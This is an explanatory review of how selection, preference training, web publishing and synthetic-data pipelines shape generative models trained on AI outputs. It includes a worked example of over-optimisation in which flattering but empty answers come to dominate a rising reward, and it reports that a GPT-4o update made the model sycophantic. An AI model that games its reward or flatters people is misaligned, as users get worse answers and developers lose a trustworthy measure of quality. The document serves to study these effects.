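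Preference training does not always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, outputs can also be more varied than the human text they should match. In some families of models, most of the narrowing happens before preference training, when developers fine-tune on example answers. Typicality bias is one of several causes of narrowing. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove this bias, because a reward model that predicts people's preferences perfectly also reproduces their taste for conventional answers.

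### Whose taste is selected

Other biases arise because a small group makes the choices for everybody. The reward model that chose the images for LAION-Aesthetics was trained on ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of AI-generated pictures. Ferbach and colleagues note a warning in the collection's documentation that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They think a similar bias is likely in JourneyDB. If these raters rarely gave high scores to a style of religious painting common in another region, the reward model would rarely give it high scores either when rating millions of images the raters never saw.

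A larger audience does not solve the problem if everyone gets the same model. OpenAI pointed out in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit all of them.

Researchers studied how models reinforce their own biases before they studied human selection. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto found that how much a model amplifies its biases depends closely on whether its outputs resemble samples from its training data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed the effects on different groups of people over many generations of models. They trained successive image generators on pictures from earlier generators, and successive classifiers on labels from earlier classifiers.

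On a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15%, and the group the researchers treated as the minority disappeared from the generated pictures. It was hard to predict which group would dominate. In a test with coloured digits, the generators drifted towards a shape like an 8, so the class that contained the digit 8 dominated.

The classifiers' decline was easy to miss. Each new classifier appeared to be almost 100% accurate when tested against its predecessor's labels, because it had learned its predecessor's mistakes as correct answers. Only a comparison with the original data exposed the decline. A developer who tests a model against ratings from people already used to its predecessors could be misled in the same way.

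Wyllie and colleagues tried to repair the damage by balancing each training batch more evenly across combinations of group and label. This narrowed the gaps between groups for digits and celebrity faces. It did not help on FairFace, a dataset balanced by race and gender, because the first generator had produced too few non-white faces for the method to select. Models supplied the labels in all these experiments, so the experiments show how a bias spreads through a loop but not how biased human raters are.

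Recruiting a wider range of raters should help where tastes differ between groups, since a minority style can survive if enough of the raters prefer it. Language models may be poor substitutes for such a panel. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), models that answered a music survey in place of real people greatly exaggerated how many people like most genres. OpenAI's models overestimated the share who like folk music by 64 percentage points, and DeepSeek's overestimated the share who like gospel by 62.

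Bias may depend on working conditions as well as on who the raters are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that raters under sustained strain reward different answers than they otherwise would. If so, a diverse panel could still share a bias because its members do the same tiring job.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Any measurable reward is a proxy for the quality people want. Selecting on a proxy helps at first if good outputs generally score higher than bad ones. But if some bad outputs score higher still, continued selection eventually favours them, which researchers call over-optimisation.

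Suppose 69% of a model's answers are useless, 30% are good and 1% are flattering but mostly empty. The useless answers have a reward and a true quality of 0, and the good ones have 1 for both. The flattering ones have a reward of 1.5 but a true quality of 0.2. When each choice is among very many answers, selection changes the averages as follows.

| Round | Share of flattering answers | Average reward | Average true quality |
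|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.13 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 83% | 1.42 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 98% | 1.49 | 0.21 |

The reward rises throughout, while true quality peaks around the third round and ends below its starting value. Stopping after three rounds would avoid most of the harm, but the reward doesn't show when to stop. To find the peak, a developer needs a measure of quality that isn't used in the selection.

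In Ferbach and colleagues' confidence experiment, the reward also kept rising while the distance between generated and real pictures grew sharply. Precision, which measures how real each picture looks, rose too, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute the growing distance mostly to the unequal class shares. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, the generated handwritten digits kept looking sharper after the model's fit to real digits had begun to worsen. None of these experiments compared a learned reward with fresh human judgements of quality over successive rounds, so they don't show when quality would peak in a real system.

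Where a reliable check of correctness exists, using it avoids the problem. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the reward comes from a proof checker or a program's tests, any advantage for wrong answers is a mistake in the specification, which developers can fix. If the reward comes from human ratings, the advantage may reflect what people chose. No comparable check exists for a poem or a picture, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that using a model as the judge instead of people can add new biases.

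### Choices made in bad faith

Some people may choose outputs in order to damage a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* considers a company that recruits users to make misleading choices on a competitor's service. The model still improves by genuine users' standards if the misleading choices broadly agree with their preferences. Improvement is no longer guaranteed when the choices oppose those preferences, and in the experiments the outputs moved steadily towards what genuine users liked least. Choices altered at random did less harm.

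Mixing in a limited amount of real data brought the outputs closer to the real pictures but did not restore the preferences of genuine users. Image quality did not fall noticeably, so checking whether the pictures looked good would not have revealed the change. Removing unusual choices is another possible defence, but it could discard the honest preferences of a minority, such as the few users who like woodcuts.

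## Does ordinary publishing and sharing online work as a filter?

People filter AI outputs when they post some online and discard others, even if they don't intend to train a model. In *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2022) argued that this selection is one reason future models will not degrade by learning from the outputs of earlier ones.

### The optimistic argument

Branwen's argument, which is about OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, starts from the idea that recognising a good picture is easier than making one. People who filter a model's pictures therefore fill the web with its better ones, which others copy, edit and imitate. When somebody posts a bad picture to mock it, with a tag such as "#dall-e-fail", the tag shows later models what a mistake looks like. Random errors do little harm because neural networks are robust to them. Consistent errors become a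 recognisable style, like Salvador Dalí's melting watches, and later models can learn to produce that style only when asked.

The first step agrees with the selection equation, provided that people choose among outputs before they post. Editing can do more than choosing because it can add information that the model lacked, as when an editor corrects a generated butterfly with eight legs by removing two.

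Posting bad pictures to mock them is riskier than deleting them, because it puts them on the web. If a developer collects a picture with its tag, a model can learn what the tag means. If the developer collects only the picture, the model trains on it just as it would if the user had posted it with praise.

The evidence on errors is mixed. When Riis added rare spelling variants to a collection of Jane Austen's writing and ran it through the training loop, the variants became less common, but so did rare words that belonged there. Consistent habits are recognisable. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found that dashes of the kind AI models favour appear about twice as often on web pages as in 2023. But no single output shows what content is missing. A photograph of a butterfly looks the same whether or not the model that made it can still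 produce woodcuts, so later models cannot pick up the loss of woodcuts the way they could pick up a style.

### Publishing without looking

People who select carefully publish less. Suppose half of a model's pictures are good. One user generates 1,000 of them in grids of four and posts one from each grid, choosing a good one whenever there is one. About 94% of this user's 250 posts are good. Another user generates 1,000 pictures and posts them all. Of the 1,250 pictures the two users post, only about 59% are good.

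Whole websites now work like the second user. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) sampled sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models, and tested 15 pages from each to find sites consisting mostly of machine-written text. Such sites made up 2.0% of the sample in late 2022 and 20.9% between January and July 2026. Both figures are lower bounds, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

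These sites were more likely than others to sell goods and services, and less likely to try to keep their visitors, for example through subscriptions. He and Govindan conclude that the sites appear to make money from one-off visits. A publisher who earns money as soon as visitors arrive has little reason to care whether they find the page useful, so readers' disappointment does little to remove bad text.

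### What links and search engines surface

Some selection happens after publication, when people link to pages and search engines rank them. To measure its effect, researchers first need to know how much AI text is online. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Since January 2025 the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 over the previous two years.

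The exact share of web pages with AI writing is uncertain. Visokay and colleagues estimated it at about 33% for pages entirely in English, whereas Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both groups used the same main detector, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes and left out pages with very little text, which may explain part of the gap.

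New text contains more AI writing than the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release, though the Pew Research Center, which published their study, notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports a similar figure from a study of the Internet Archive, about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. The marketing firm Graphite found a higher share among new articles, which has stayed at about half since January 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

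Three comparisons suggest that the more visible parts of the web contain less AI text. The figure for Google comes from eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*.

| Source | Less selected text | More visible text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites | 11.6% of pages on the most-linked sites |
| He and Govindan | 20.9% of sites in Common Crawl (2026) | 13.6% of sites in Bing results (2025) |
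| Graphite, in The Star and eWeek | About 50% of new articles | 14% of top Google results |

If Google had chosen only from new articles, the last row would mean that it favoured human articles by about six to one. The real advantage is probably smaller, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT. The Bing results are older than the crawl, so the growth of AI text over time explains some of the difference between them. The gap between the most-linked and least-linked sites barely changed when Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. However, the most-linked sites include large institutions that may use less AI, so the gap doesn't prove that readers reject AI text.

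Search engines also let some machine-written sites through. He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions, and about two thirds of the searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top 20 results.

Even a good ranking affects training only if developers use it. In a crawl, an unread page counts as much as a popular one. In the archives Visokay and colleagues studied, the most-linked sites held about 4% of the pages on average, but someone following links at random would spend about 30% of their time there. Copying good outputs may not give them more weight in training either, since developers often remove duplicates first.

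A ranking based on engagement, such as clicks or likes, can also reward luck. Imagine two equally good articles with one click each. The ranking sends each new reader to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. In the long run, the first article's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. Its popularity then depends on early chance rather than quality.

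### Repeating what is common

Riis distinguishes descriptive from normative publication. In descriptive publication, people and models publish text that follows patterns already common in the public record, without applying any standard of quality. In normative publication, they apply a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty. Riis's Theorem 2 describes where each can settle when the collection of text is very large.

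For example, in a text that repeats 0011 forever, a 0 is followed by 0 half the time and by 1 half the time, and the same is true of a 1. A model that looks back only one symbol learns these odds, so its output is as random as coin flips. A model that looks back two symbols can reproduce the text perfectly. The original contains only four blocks of three symbols (001, 011, 110 and 100), while the first model produces all eight possible blocks equally often.

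Suppose the short-memory model writes a fifth of the text in each round, and the rest repeats existing blocks in their current proportions. The share of the four original blocks falls from 100% to 90% after one round and 55% after ten, approaching the 50% they would have in coin flips. At 50%, the pattern is gone, so looking back two symbols no longer helps predict the next one. By Theorem 2, a short-context model can fully reproduce the text in every stable result of descriptive publication. More thinking before publication does not help if nobody applies a standard.

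If editors instead filled the other four fifths with text that follows the pattern, the four blocks would stay at 90%, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the published text and the short-memory model's version at about 0.53 bits per block.

For the normative rules that Riis analyses, this gap stays above zero when the standard demands structure that the short-context model cannot produce. It can never exceed

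L · log2 s bits,

where s is the number of different symbols and L is how many symbols longer the blocks are than the model's window. The window includes the symbol being predicted. The formula follows from the fact that one symbol out of s carries at most log2 s bits. In the example, L is 1 and s is 2, so the limit is 1 bit, which the perfect 0011 text reaches.

Riis also compared the two kinds of publication in a calculation with five symbols, a three-symbol window and five-symbol blocks. After 40 generations, the gap under descriptive publication was below 0.00001 bits. Under normative publication it settled at 2.57 bits, about 55% of the limit of 4.64. (A heading beside one of the graphs gives 0.109, but the caption and the appendix both give 2.57.)

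The normative result is weaker evidence for human filtering than it may seem, because 80% of each generation's text in that run came from a fixed source that Riis had created in advance with long-range structure. That source works like a large supply of outside data, not like readers choosing among a model's outputs. A filter that could only choose among outputs would have to reject almost everything, since the coin-flipping model produces 20 symbols in the 0011 pattern only once in about 262,000 attempts.

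Riis does not claim that modern language models follow these equations exactly. Modern models look back over thousands of words, so they can preserve much longer patterns than the models in the theorem. But the result still suggests that it matters how much of a text people judge before they share it. Someone who shares an article because of its headline has judged about a dozen words, so that choice does little to protect the quality of the argument further down.

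### A filter for text that can continue

Riis also tried a filter on the Conan Doyle model. The filter favoured words from which the model could continue for five more steps without backing off to a context shorter than two words.

The filtered model kept using its full two-word context for longer than the unfiltered one, but its text became more repetitive. The filter selected against words that led to rarely seen combinations, so it favored text that was easy to continue, whether or not that text was good.

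Later models can inherit the effects of such a filter without applying it themselves. Riis proved that a model trained to predict the next word in filtered text learns the filtered probabilities, as far as its design allows. In tests, a model based on word counts and a small neural network both moved towards those probabilities. A website's publishing habits can therefore influence models trained on its text, including models its owners don't know about.

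### Finished work without the failed attempts

Even a strict standard of correctness can remove useful material. People usually publish the program that passes its tests, not the versions that failed. Riis argues that this helps a learner who only needs to reproduce finished work, because there are fewer failed attempts to imitate. But it can harm a learner who needs to debug programs, search for proofs or explore a scientific question, because failed attempts show how to notice a mistake and what to try next.

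For example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 20-step proof. It makes at least one mistake in about 64% of its attempts. If it was trained only on finished proofs, it has no examples of someone noticing that kind of mistake and going back. In the selection equation, failed attempts have a fitness of zero, so they disappear in the first round no matter how useful they would be for training.

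This gives some support to Branwen's point about mocked pictures. Public failures can be useful training data if people label them clearly, and an explanation of what went wrong is more useful than a joke.

### Scoring agreement instead of truth

Online, people often judge an answer by whether others agree with it. Gilestro simulated an extreme version of this with 60 agents evolving over 80 generations. Each agent had 12 genes whose effects depended on one another. An agent's score was

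g · true fitness + (1 − g) · conformity,

where g is the weight given to reality and conformity is how closely the agent agrees with the rest of the population.

When g, the weight of true fitness in the score, was zero, the population settled confidently on a wrong answer, well below what agents reached when true fitness counted. Gilestro points out that this failure follows from the design, because agents that earn points only for agreement will converge on agreement.

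Suppose 60% of agents give a wrong answer and 40% the right one, and each answer's fitness equals the share of agents who give it. The wrong answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, only because it was more common at the start.

If the right answer has a truth score of 1 and the wrong one has a score of 0, a right answer with 40% support spreads when g is above about 17%. If only 1% of agents know the right answer, g must be above 49%. A little checking against reality can therefore settle a close dispute, but much more is needed when few agents know the right answer.

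Gilestro's simulation shows that agreement among models, or among people who have all read the same model's answers, cannot replace a check against something outside the group. Votes on real websites may not behave as they do in the simulation, since people also use their own knowledge when they vote.

### When AI changes the people who select

The discussion so far has treated people as unchanging while the models change. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) studied how relying on AI to learn and create might affect human culture. They call the possible loss of human variety and innovation "cultural collapse".

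In this model, each person tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. They fall short by α on average, but results vary by β, so a few people do better than the person they copied. These few become the examples for the next generation. People who use AI as a *complement* ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while those who use it as a *substitute* let it do most of the work. Both uses reduce α and β, but using AI as a substitute reduces them more.

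In one comparison, complements cut the error by 20% and the variation by 5%, while substitutes cut both by half. The table applies these percentages to a group of 1,000 people with α = 5 and β = 1, values chosen here for illustration. It shows skill relative to the best person in the previous generation.

| Use of AI | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
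| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitutes help the average person most, so people who compare their results with others' tend to switch to them. But with substitutes, the best person improves less in each generation, and everyone else learns from that person. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the population that started with some substitute users led at first, but the one that started with complement users overtook it after 18 generations.

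When anyone could copy anyone else, substitutes took over. Complements could win only if people mostly copied others in their own group, which gave groups that kept their variety time to pull ahead. In one simulation, complements won when 85% of encounters were within the group. In a wider test with other settings, that share had to exceed about 90%.

Branwen raised a related worry in 2022. New styles usually start out less polished than established ones, so they need small communities partly shielded from fashion. If AI floods every niche with excellent work, attention becomes scarce and a new style may disappear before anyone develops it.

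Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. They also note that AI might speed up learning so much that culture reaches a very high level before progress slows. Their simulations do not retrain any AI model, so they do not measure model collapse directly.

They do call into question the assumption that fresh human data will stay as diverse as it has been. Gilestro's formula for the diversity of a training loop treats the diversity of human work, H*, as fixed. If reliance on AI reduced H* by a fifth, the loop would settle at a diversity a fifth lower, even if developers added the same number of human examples.

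## What do real training pipelines show?

AI developers do not control how readers and search engines filter the public web, but in their own pipelines they decide what their models generate and which outputs the next model trains on. They use this synthetic data in both pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training covers the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

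Developers have used synthetic data at large scale since at least 2024. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), more than 98% of the data for alignment, the part of post-training that shapes how a model responds to people, was synthetic. NVIDIA also released the reward model under a permissive licence, so other developers can use it to score outputs.

### From source documents to training examples

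Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset, with about 400 billion tokens in total. The main steps were:

1. The developers chose high-quality source material, called seeds, from several fields.
2. A model turned the useful content of these seeds into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning, using a series of prompts.
3. Where the developers filtered generated solutions by their answers, they treated the model's most common answer as the correct one.
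4. They ran generated code and tested it.

Treating the model's most common answer as correct works if its mistakes are scattered. If 40% of its attempts are right and the rest give many different wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common. But if half of its attempts give the same wrong answer, the filter keeps those attempts and rejects every correct solution.

*Agent-R$^2$* (2026) describes how its developers turned 10,000 seed documents into about 4,000 office tasks for AI agents. A model first checked whether each document described a workflow, and the developers discarded about 2,200 that did not. They then searched for real files to attach to each task and kept only files the model judged highly relevant. This step removed another 3,800 documents.

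Since 40% of the seeds survived, these filters could increase the share of any kind of document by at most a factor of 2.5. They could also remove a kind completely. Work that people do mostly by phone, for example, may leave too few files to pass the second step, even if it is common in real offices.

Other developers add synthetic data to a much larger body of human material. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), synthetic data makes up about 13% of the training mix for the smaller model, XS.2. The developers drew it from a pool of about 4.4 trillion generated tokens and used it to add formats that were scarce in their other sources. For web pages, they extracted the text, rejected clearly bad pages, ranked the rest and sampled with quotas, which can keep highly ranked kinds of page from crowding out the others.

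The model that writes the data often belongs to another developer. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), NVIDIA used the Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek to generate one of its public training sets, which covers mathematics, code and general questions. EngGPT2 trained on that set, and so did the German-English model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). The mathematics part alone supplies 4.1% of the German-English model's training tokens, because the developers repeated it five times. Six synthetic code collections from NVIDIA supply another 5%.

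The loop therefore runs between companies as well as within them. If Qwen3 tends to explain fractions in a particular way, several unrelated developers can pass that tendency on to their models. Comparing those models would not reveal the bias, because they would all share it.

### Rewriting human text

A common method is to have a model rephrase human web pages, for example as questions and answers. This adds little new information about the world, but it can help a model use what the pages already contain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model often could not answer questions about a fact it had read up to 100 times in the same words, but could when the fact was worded in varied ways during training.

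The same paper cites experiments in which NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, a partly rewritten web collection, averaged 60.1 on ten tests, compared with 57.0 and 53.2 for models trained on two collections of filtered web text. The collections also contain different pages, so rewriting may not account for the whole gain.

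Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) more carefully isolated the effect of rewriting in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They had a small model rewrite web pages in four formats, then trained new models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. The table shows average scores on 12 tests. Training on the best collection of ordinary web text gave a score of 13.77.

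| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Without ordinary web text mixed in, three of the four rewritten formats did no better than the web collection. Adding web text made little difference for the maths problems, less than the variation between repeated runs. For the other formats, it mainly restored performance on tests of everyday language and common sense. Even in mixtures, the rewritten formats did worse than ordinary web text on some of these tests, but much better on reading comprehension.

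Rewriting can also make low-quality pages useful. A model trained only on high-quality pages scored 11.82. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of those pages with rewritten low-quality ones, the score rose to 12.99.

In the largest controlled study of how much training data should be synthetic, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Text that a model had rephrased worked best at about 30% of the mix. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone, while rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text. For synthetic textbook-style passages, the best share was often below 5% in smaller training runs.

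Niklaus and colleagues found the best results at a much higher synthetic share, between 60% and 80%. But they tested models on benchmark questions, while the Meta study tested how well models predicted human text from many sources. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from training text that resembles the format of the tests. A developer who wants high benchmark scores may therefore prefer more synthetic data than one who wants a model that predicts human writing well.

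The Meta researchers also projected that, with unlimited data and model size, models trained on mixtures of natural and synthetic text would reach lower error than models trained on natural web text alone. This can be consistent with Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that even a small synthetic share causes lasting harm, because their theory assumes that the human training data come from the same distribution as the test data. The Meta researchers trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on other collections, including Wikipedia articles. When the available human data match the goal poorly, synthetic data can improve on them.

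All these experiments cover a single round of generation and training, but *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method with repeated rounds. The developers train a model until it stops improving, adjust the rewriting model, rewrite the human documents again and add the new versions to the training set. They reward the rewriting model for rewrites that are well written, faithful to the source and useful to the current model.

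Factual errors do not accumulate over the rounds, because each round rewrites the original human documents rather than the previous round's output. Suppose each rewrite gets 1% of a document's facts wrong. In the fiftieth round, a rewrite of the original would have 99% of the facts right. If each round had started from the previous rewrite, about 60% would be right. The method protects facts better than style, because the rewriting model changes every round and its style can drift.

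### Training on answers that passed a check

In mathematics and programming, a developer can let a model attempt a problem many times and train it on the attempts that succeed. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes two early methods. ReST-EM repeatedly filters a model's own solutions with a yes-or-no check, such as whether a program gives the correct output. STaR builds a collection of model-written explanations for mathematics and common-sense questions. In Amin and colleagues' experiment, this kind of filter raised the share of new maths problems solved from 22% to 37%.

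Reinforcement learning for reasoning models works on the same principle. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. They predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o's overall capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

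It is hard to say how much of that gain came from checking answers, because developers made several changes within a few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that they used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power when answering, and had them write out their reasoning. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed faster progress around that time. The fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Epoch AI suggests this may be because reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, selection improved the skills that developers chose to reward and did less for others.

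### OpenAI's pretraining record

Models kept improving through 2026 as synthetic data spread. The clearest public record of pretraining is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5.

Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, the measure that Shumailov and colleagues used. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and record the probability it assigns to "chocolate". We repeat this for every token in a test text, then average the negative logarithms of the probabilities to get the log-perplexity. A lower value means the model predicts the text better.

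*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to choosing among about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, calculated that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has reported progress. A chart in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows the error of Anthropic's models falling over time.

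This record is hard to reconcile with a general decline in quality. However, OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, so the figures are little evidence of how the models handle dialect words, minor historical figures or unusual styles of prose. Developers can also check synthetic code automatically. And if AI tools wrote some of the test code, it may be easier for later models to predict because it resembles their own outputs.

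The exact shape of the curve is uncertain too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artefact of the measurement, although the post expresses doubt about this.

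According to the same post, pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. This is some evidence that models can improve greatly by training on scored attempts, even without better pretraining.

The faster progress in 2026 could have causes other than synthetic data. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its pretraining for two years, and could then apply two years of research at once and train larger models. gw offers this as the default explanation against which to judge others, not as an established fact.

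Better data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They did not investigate synthetic data, so the result shows the value of collecting and filtering data in general. They suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have more room to store useful material alongside poor material.

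### Are the bleakest experiments realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions unlike those at leading AI companies. Many well-known experiments replace all the data in each round. The researchers say companies instead pretrain on growing collections of real and synthetic data, improve the quality of their data and use more computing power each time.

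The pipelines described above mostly support this picture of pretraining. Human material made up most of Laguna's training mix, and Niklaus and colleagues generated synthetic text from human pages. Post-training can look more like the pessimistic experiments, since almost all of Nemotron-4's alignment data were synthetic. But unlike the models in a closed loop, each new model can still start post-training from a base trained on human text.

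The main objection to the optimistic view is that average scores can fail to reflect losses of rare content. Xie and Hu warn that models trained on their own outputs tend to get better at common cases but worse at rare and difficult ones. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves note that the average error on all real data can stay steady while the error on its improbable parts rises.

For example, suppose 1% of the tokens in a test are rare. A new model's log-perplexity on them rises from 6 to 8, which makes them about seven times less probable. On all other tokens it falls from 0.93 to 0.85. The average improves from 0.98 to 0.92, so it doesn't reveal that the model got worse on rare tokens.

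An improving average also doesn't show whether the model would have done better with more human data. Companies change model size, computing power, training methods and data at the same time, and nobody trains a second frontier model on human data alone for comparison.

### How varied are the outputs of released models?

Niklaus and colleagues compared the variety of outputs from several released models. They asked two of similar size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, to turn web pages into maths problems with solutions and examined 1,000 outputs from each. All of Qwen 3's outputs contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. But 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. In a sample of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs, 7,619 began with "Problem:".

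New models learned more from SmolLM2's rewrites than from Qwen 3's, scoring 16.55 on average across the four formats compared with 14.49, even though a filter that preferred complete solutions would have favoured Qwen 3. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to "template collapse", in which a generator's outputs are so uniform that a new model can learn little from them. But across their experiments, uniformity was only weakly linked to poor results, with a correlation of −0.29. SmolLM2's own training also included rewriting, which may explain part of its advantage.

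These measurements compare different models, while the earlier findings on fine-tuning and preference training compare stages in one model's training. To find out whether variety falls from one release to the next, a developer would need to test successive models with the same prompts and sampling settings. Xie and Hu list warning signs: frequent tokens become more probable, the number of distinct phrases falls, and performance on rare names and topics gets worse. A company could publish these figures alongside its average error without revealing its training data.

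### Possible reasons for success

The evidence is strongest for keeping human data. In both controlled studies of pretraining, which held model size and the amount of training fixed, mixtures of human and synthetic text usually did better than synthetic text alone. Those studies show a benefit within one round, and the earlier experiments on accumulation show that keeping old data also helps over several rounds.

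Researchers have trained the same model with and without a filter in small experiments, and the results strongly support automatic checks. These checks probably also contribute a lot to released models in mathematics and code, but comparing GPT-4o with o3 cannot isolate their effect because other things changed at the same time.

Rewriting benefits little from a very large generator. Niklaus and colleagues got no consistent benefit from generators with more than 1 billion parameters, except with one complicated prompt. In the Meta study, a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. The facts come from the human-written page, so the generator needs only enough skill to restate them.

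Teaching a model to reason is probably different. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese model trained on text generated by existing Qwen models. The largest generated step-by-step mathematics, and the smallest generated summaries of poor web pages. The new model could therefore learn skills from models other than its own earlier versions. A company that already has the best model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so it must rely on checks, new human data or discoveries by the model itself.

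The small number of generations so far could also explain the lack of visible damage. Even if each of the 13 models in OpenAI's record had trained only on its predecessor's outputs, drift would have had little time to build up. By Benati and colleagues' formula, a phrase that began with ten copies per training set would have a 21% chance of vanishing within 13 rounds, and one with a hundred copies would almost certainly survive. Biases build up faster than drift but can still be easy to miss. Over the same 13 rounds, a 5% preference for one of two equally common styles would raise its share from 50% to about 65%.

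Human preference is the hardest factor to credit, because none of the gains measured above isolates its effect. Patel and Han note that OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset in their comparison, contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. But those votes selected pages that people had written, and the later collections that produced better models were also much larger. Niklaus and colleagues selected their high-quality pages with a program based on a language model's ratings of educational value, not on people's choices. When OpenAI added a new signal from users' ratings in the GPT-4o update, the model became more sycophantic.
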